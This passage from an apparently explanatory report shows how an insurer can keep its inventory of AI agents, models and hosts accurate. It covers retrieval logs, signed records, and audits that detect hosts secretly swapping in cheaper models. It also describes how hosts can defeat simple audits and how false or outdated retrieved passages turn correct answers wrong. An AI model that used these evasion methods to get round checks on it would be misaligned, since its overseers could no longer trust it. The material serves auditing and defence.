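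A retrieval log has a line for each passage an agent receives, with the claim number, time, query, snapshot name, passage identifier and hash. For web results, the line also needs the passage's text, since the insurer has no snapshot to look it up in. At 2,000 claims a day, with ten searches per claim and five passages per search, the log would grow by 100,000 lines a day, which is easy to store. The log will contain customers' details, so it needs its own access rules.

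The retrieval software should write the log, because H's model might cite its sources incorrectly. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) distinguishes a citation, which the model only asserts, from a "receipt", which an outsider can check against a saved file.

The inventory and the log answer different questions:

| Question | Where to look |
|---|---|
| Which agents stop if P4 withdraws E? | Inventory |
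| Which agents can read the policy documents? | Inventory |
| Which claims relied on a clause that turned out to be wrong? | Log |
| What did the web search return for this claim? | Log |

### How one collection can mislead different models

The query for shared base models found no problem with using the fraud checker to check the coverage analyst. However, if the fraud checker relies on the clauses that the policy searcher found for the coverage analyst, both agents may apply a withdrawn wording that is still in the archive.

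An outdated document can cause a model to answer incorrectly when it would otherwise have been right. Ahmed and colleagues collected 317 cases in which official medical, legal, software or platform guidance had changed. They gave models an outdated document and counted how often it turned a correct answer into a wrong one. In one comparison, this happened to 30% of a Llama model's answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. When the researchers also told the models to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. Stronger models were affected too, with one outdated document overturning 74 of GPT-5.5's 83 correct medical answers.

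Adding dates to the documents helped little, but the larger Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 test cases once the researchers stated when the old guidance had stopped applying. The insurer should therefore store each policy wording's start and end dates and pass them to the model with the text. Simply preferring the newest document would be a mistake, because a claim for a March flood depends on the wording in force in March.

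Mohanty and colleagues tested models from three companies (Claude, Mistral Small and Llama 3.2) on the same retrieved passages, some of them deliberately false. When one passage in five was false, the system gave the false answer to 13% of the questions, and when two in five were false, it gave the false answer to 42%. The models agreed most, at 0.96 on a scale up to 1, when 99% of the answers were false. The system sometimes discarded correct passages before the models voted, so the models did not cause every error. The result is still a strong reason not to treat agreement between models from different companies as confirmation when they have all read the same text.

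Sánchez provides weaker evidence from a more realistic task. Models from six companies each searched the same set of financial documents to answer 41 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.43, or 0.21 under a revised scoring method. The shared documents may not explain this correlation, since some questions could have been hard for every model.

Such failures can be hard to notice while the agents are working. *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examined 614 runs in which agents received corrupted outside information. In 15.3% of runs, the agents took much the same steps as usual but got the wrong result, and in 40.3% they departed from their usual steps but recovered.

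The insurer's query should therefore compare the collections each pair of agents relies on, directly or through another agent, as well as their base models. If a checker shares a collection with the agent it checks, the insurer should give the checker another source. For example, the payment reviewer could take the policy limit from the insurer's customer database instead of the passages the policy searcher found.

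## Checking the inventory and keeping it current

An inventory can be wrong in three ways. An entry can be missing, as P4's embedding model was from the insurer's first list. An entry can also be false, for instance if V named the wrong model, or out of date because the model has changed since somebody wrote the entry. A check for one of these problems will usually miss the other two.

### Is the record complete?

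OWASP's AIBOM generator builds a CycloneDX file from a model's page on Hugging Face and scores the file's completeness out of 100. Erfan and colleagues ran it on the 97,940 public models with more than 100 downloads. In each of five categories, the tool multiplies the share of fields present by a weight:

| Category | Weight | Mean coverage | Mean points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.0 |
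| Metadata | 20 | 40.0% | 8.0 |
| Basic facts about the model | 20 | 81.8% | 16.4 |
| Model card | 30 | 19.5% | 5.9 |
| External links | 10 | 68.0% | 6.8 |

The points add up to about 57, and deductions for missing important fields bring the mean score down to 54.3. No file scored more than 68.7.

The 100% for required fields is weak evidence that the files describe their models well. The four fields are the name of the file format, the format's version, the file's serial number and the file's own version. A program can fill in all of them without any information about the model, so every file starts with 20 points. Counting fields can also mislead when the fields do describe the model. Almost every file had a description, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions contained more than placeholder text.

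The generator may have caused some of the gaps. The fields for intended use and ethical considerations were empty in every file, and it seems unlikely that all 97,940 publishers left out this information. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the generator extracts information may have affected which fields it filled.

None of the fields in their breakdown records a base model or a host, which is a bigger problem for the insurer. A high score would therefore do little to help it find agents that share a model. The insurer would do better to count unknowns in the five fields it needs for each agent: model, base model, producer, host and supplier. Its first table had 6 unknowns in 40 fields (15%), four of them for the payment reviewer. Now that V has named its model and the insurer has traced H's, only the base model of A-mini is unknown (2.5%).

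That count can't reveal a missing row. The embedding and reranking models were missing from the first table, so they didn't add to the count of unknowns. To find missing entries, the insurer has to compare the inventory with a separate source, such as the log of model calls.

### What a signature proves

CISA's 2026 list added a digital signature to the minimum elements. To sign its model list, V computes a hash of the file and combines it with a key that only V holds. The insurer checks the signature with V's public key. If anyone has changed a single character of the file since V signed it, the check fails.

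The signature shows who signed the list and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the list is right. If V wrote "Model B" by mistake, the signature would still be valid. CISA treats accuracy and completeness as separate matters and leaves the methods for checking them outside its minimum elements. A signature is still worth asking for because it would make it hard for V to deny later that it made the statement.

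In *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond*, Nathanson, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's attempt to fill in a detailed AIBOM. Many entries relied on publishers' statements that nobody could verify, and filling in the form by hand took too much work to continue at scale. After a second trial, on the laboratory's own AI platform, they recommended recording a source, web address, confidence level and notes for each field. They also wanted a date for each answer and a review cycle.

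The insurer can do this with custom properties. For the base model of A-coverage, the source is the insurer's own fine-tuning request, so confidence is high. For the payment reviewer's model, the only source is V's statement. Both fields contain "A", so a reader would trust them equally without these properties.

### Tying the record to the files

A program can produce stronger evidence by writing the record while the work is happening. Erfan and colleagues describe a tool, AIBoMGen, that does this during training. It records the datasets, the model's details and the computing environment, so nobody has to remember months later which data went into the model. It then signs the record along with hashes and attestations, which are signed statements about how a file was made.

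Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, in *TAIBOM*, extend the idea to the whole life of a model. For L-letters, the method would work like this:

1. The insurer signs a hash of the training letters and a hash of the training code.
2. The record of the training run points to both, and to the settings used.
3. The insurer signs a hash of the finished weights, linked to that record.
4. Before the letter writer starts, its software computes the hash of the weights again and compares it with the signed one.

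Step 4 would detect swapped weights. If somebody asked which letters the model was trained on, the insurer could follow the links back to them and check that they hadn't changed.

Safronov and colleagues caution that "trusted" here does not mean "secure". The chain depends on honest signers and well-guarded keys, and a signed dataset can still be bad. They have not yet worked out how to withdraw the attestations if a dataset later turns out to be poisoned. Because signing very large datasets in full is impractical, they suggest signing a sample of the blocks. Their comparison with CycloneDX and SPDX is based on the features of each format and includes no measurements.

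Both tools suit models that the insurer trains or runs itself. Model A runs on P1's servers, so the insurer has no weights to hash and has to judge the model by its answers.

### Does the host run the model it names?

A host can save money by answering with a cheaper model than the one the customer pays for. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for this among "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers of access to well-known models. They compared answers from 24 model endpoints at three such services with the patterns of known models. Eleven endpoints failed the check, and three more differed substantially from the official model. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers.

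Those figures do not apply to an established cloud company like C, because the researchers excluded documented resale channels. They are more relevant to V, which might be buying access to Model A from a cheap intermediary. Zhang and colleagues also stress that a match with another model supports a suspicion but does not prove it, and that a service that passes today may switch models tomorrow.

**Comparing two sets of answers.** The method that much later work builds on comes from Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*. The tester sends the same prompts to the host and to a reference copy of the model, several times each, and counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. The distance between the two sources is:

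distance = (average match between two host answers) + (average match between two reference answers) − 2 × (average match between a host answer and a reference answer)

If both sources run the same model in the same way, the measured difference between their answers should be close to zero. With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median power (chance of detecting a real change) of 77.4% for changes such as compression and watermarking. In summer 2024 it flagged 11 of 31 endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models, for less than $1 per audit. A flag meant only that an endpoint's answers differed from those of Meta's published weights. The cause could be compression, an unusual setting or a swapped model.

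The test is much weaker against a host that substitutes another model only some of the time. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed answers from a large Llama model with answers from a compressed copy of it. When a fifth of the answers came from the copy, the test flagged the substitution about as often as it would by chance.

Cai and colleagues found that simpler checks were easy to defeat. A host can recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the real model. Asking the model its name is even less reliable, because a one-line instruction was usually enough to make Google's Gemma answer "Llama". Log probabilities, the scores a model assigns to possible tokens, give stronger evidence, but the tester needs a reference copy of the model to compare them with. In March 2025, several large hosts, including Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock,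 did not return them.

**Looking for odd answers.** Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, had more success with partial substitution. Their test needs only text from the host, but the tester must be able to run the claimed model:

1. Send the host 200 ordinary prompts.
2. Feed each answer to the local copy and measure how surprising it is. A token's surprise is minus the logarithm of the probability that the local copy gave it.
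3. Calculate a score for each answer: z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation.
4. Adjust the assumed temperature, a setting that controls randomness, until the scores centre on zero. This removes most of the effect of honest settings, which tend to shift all the answers together.
5. Count the answers whose z is still above 3. Raise the alarm if there are more than honest settings would produce, which in these experiments meant more than five to eight.

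On 26 honest endpoints, the false-alarm rate was never above 6.9%. An audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and a few minutes on one processor. Mei and colleagues then replaced 10% of the answers with ones from other models. These are the detection rates when the host claimed to run Qwen3.8-27B:

| Model behind the replaced answers | Short answers | Longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
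| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from another host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |

Under the same conditions, with short answers, adapted versions of the 2024 test and the test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) never detected the previous release.

The last row matters most for an inventory. The test caught a model from another company almost every time, but with longer answers it could miss the previous release of the same model almost entirely. When a quarter of the answers came from that release on the developer's own platform, the test raised an alarm in only 7% of audits. A clean result is therefore good evidence of the model family but weak evidence of the exact version. An alarm also doesn't prove that the host swapped the model. One honest host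 that added its own system prompt set off the alarm in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones.

If one audit has a 33% chance of catching the substitution, six independent monthly audits have a 91% chance of catching it at least once (1 − 0.67⁶). Repeating the audit also makes a false alarm more likely. The honest Qwen endpoint with the highest false-alarm rate on short answers (3.5%) would have a 19% chance of at least one false alarm in six months, though at most endpoints the chance would be around 1%. The insurer should rerun the test after a single alarm before accusing anyone.

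**Closed models.** The insurer can't run Model B, so it can't use this test on the fraud checker, but it can buy Model B directly from P2 and compare the answers with those it gets through C. *KBF* (2026) describes such a test, which uses questions that the official model answers consistently and, where useful, that a cheaper model answers differently. It detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved the host money and raised no false alarms in 16 honest cases. With so few honest cases, that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 17%. No such comparison can detect P2 changing the model on its own servers, because the reference answers would change too.

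*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out that many other methods require access to a model's internal activity or a trusted monitor inside the host, which customers of hosted services don't have. Cai and colleagues consider trusted execution environments the most promising option. These are protected areas of a processor that can issue a signed statement of which code and weights they have loaded. On one Nvidia chip, this protection reduced the output of a small Llama model by about 3% when 64 requests ran at once, and by 15% with a single request. The slowdown seems acceptable, but the host has to offer the service, and the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer. The insurer could ask C for these statements when the contract comes up for renewal.

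### When the model changes and the code does not

A correct entry can become wrong when the model behind an alias changes. If P1 points "A" to a new version, the intake agent keeps working as before, but the inventory still lists the old version.

If the insurer pins the version, so that the agent requests one exact release, the entry stays correct for longer. But when P1 retires that release, every call will fail until somebody changes the model name. The insurer should still pin the version for the payment drafter, since a sudden stop is safer than an untested model drafting payments. For the document reader, an alias may be good enough if the insurer checks the log every day for a new version.

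Even when a model version is pinned, its host may alter the compression or default settings without changing the version name. Gao and colleagues' test can detect some of these changes in closed models as well, because the reference can be the same service's earlier answers. The insurer would save about 250 answers on the day it approves a model and compare new ones with them each month. If the distance between the old and new answers grows, it should repeat its tests on old claims.

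CISA calls for a new SBOM for each new version or update, and a revised one whenever the author finds an error or learns something new about a component. This works well for installed software, where a new release is easy to notice. But when a provider changes a hosted model, the customer may not be told. If P1 changes the model without notice and the insurer hasn't released a new version of its own software, nothing prompts the insurer to update its SBOM.

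For cloud software that changes very often, CISA suggests that a customer could fetch a snapshot of the current list through an API, though it says the subject needs more work. A snapshot can still miss a change that lasts only an hour. If P1 offered such an API, the insurer could store a snapshot every night and use its own call log for the hours in between.

The insurer should also keep every old version of the inventory. If P1 announces in March that one version of Model A misread dates, the insurer will need to know which agents were using that version in December.

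### A routine for keeping it current

Most updates should follow from an event, not from the calendar:

| Event | What to update |
|---|---|
| Somebody changes an agent's model, fallback, tools or permissions | The agent's entry, as part of the same release |
| The log shows a new version behind an alias | The version, and the date of the first call to it |
| A provider announces a retirement | The end date, for every agent that uses the model |
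| V announces a change, or adds an AI company to its subprocessor list | The payment reviewer's entry, after asking V |
| The hash of a downloaded model changes | A new entry, with the base model "unknown" until someone checks it |
| Somebody corrects an error or finishes a test | The field, its source and its date |

Document collections already get a new snapshot name whenever they change, so they don't need a row here.

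People forget to report changes, so the insurer also needs to compare its call logs with the inventory every day. A program takes a random sample of logged calls and looks up each combination of agent, responding model and server address in the inventory. Any call without a match goes to a named person, who either corrects the inventory or finds out why the agent used that model. If 0.1% of calls have no match, a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰).

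The share of calls that match the inventory is a useful measure, but a high share can hide an unlisted agent that makes few calls. At 2,000 claims a day and 32 calls per claim, the system makes 64,000 calls a day. If 99.9% of them match, the other 64 could all come from one unlisted agent that handles flood claims. The insurer should also compare every distinct combination in the log with the inventory, however rare. The log won't include calls inside V's product, so the insurer should report the payment reviewer separately, with the date of V's last answer.

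A few other figures are worth tracking each month:

| Measure | What could make it misleading |
|---|---|
| Share of needed fields marked "unknown" | It falls if somebody replaces "unknown" with a guess |
| Share of fields with evidence beyond the supplier's word | A test from last year still counts unless the insurer sets an expiry date |
| Days since someone last confirmed each entry | Clicking "confirm" without checking resets it |
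| Days between a change and its entry in the inventory | It leaves out changes that nobody has noticed |

The insurer can test the daily comparison with a drill. Once a quarter, an employee switches a test agent to a different model without telling the people who maintain the inventory. If the comparison works, they should find the change the next day.
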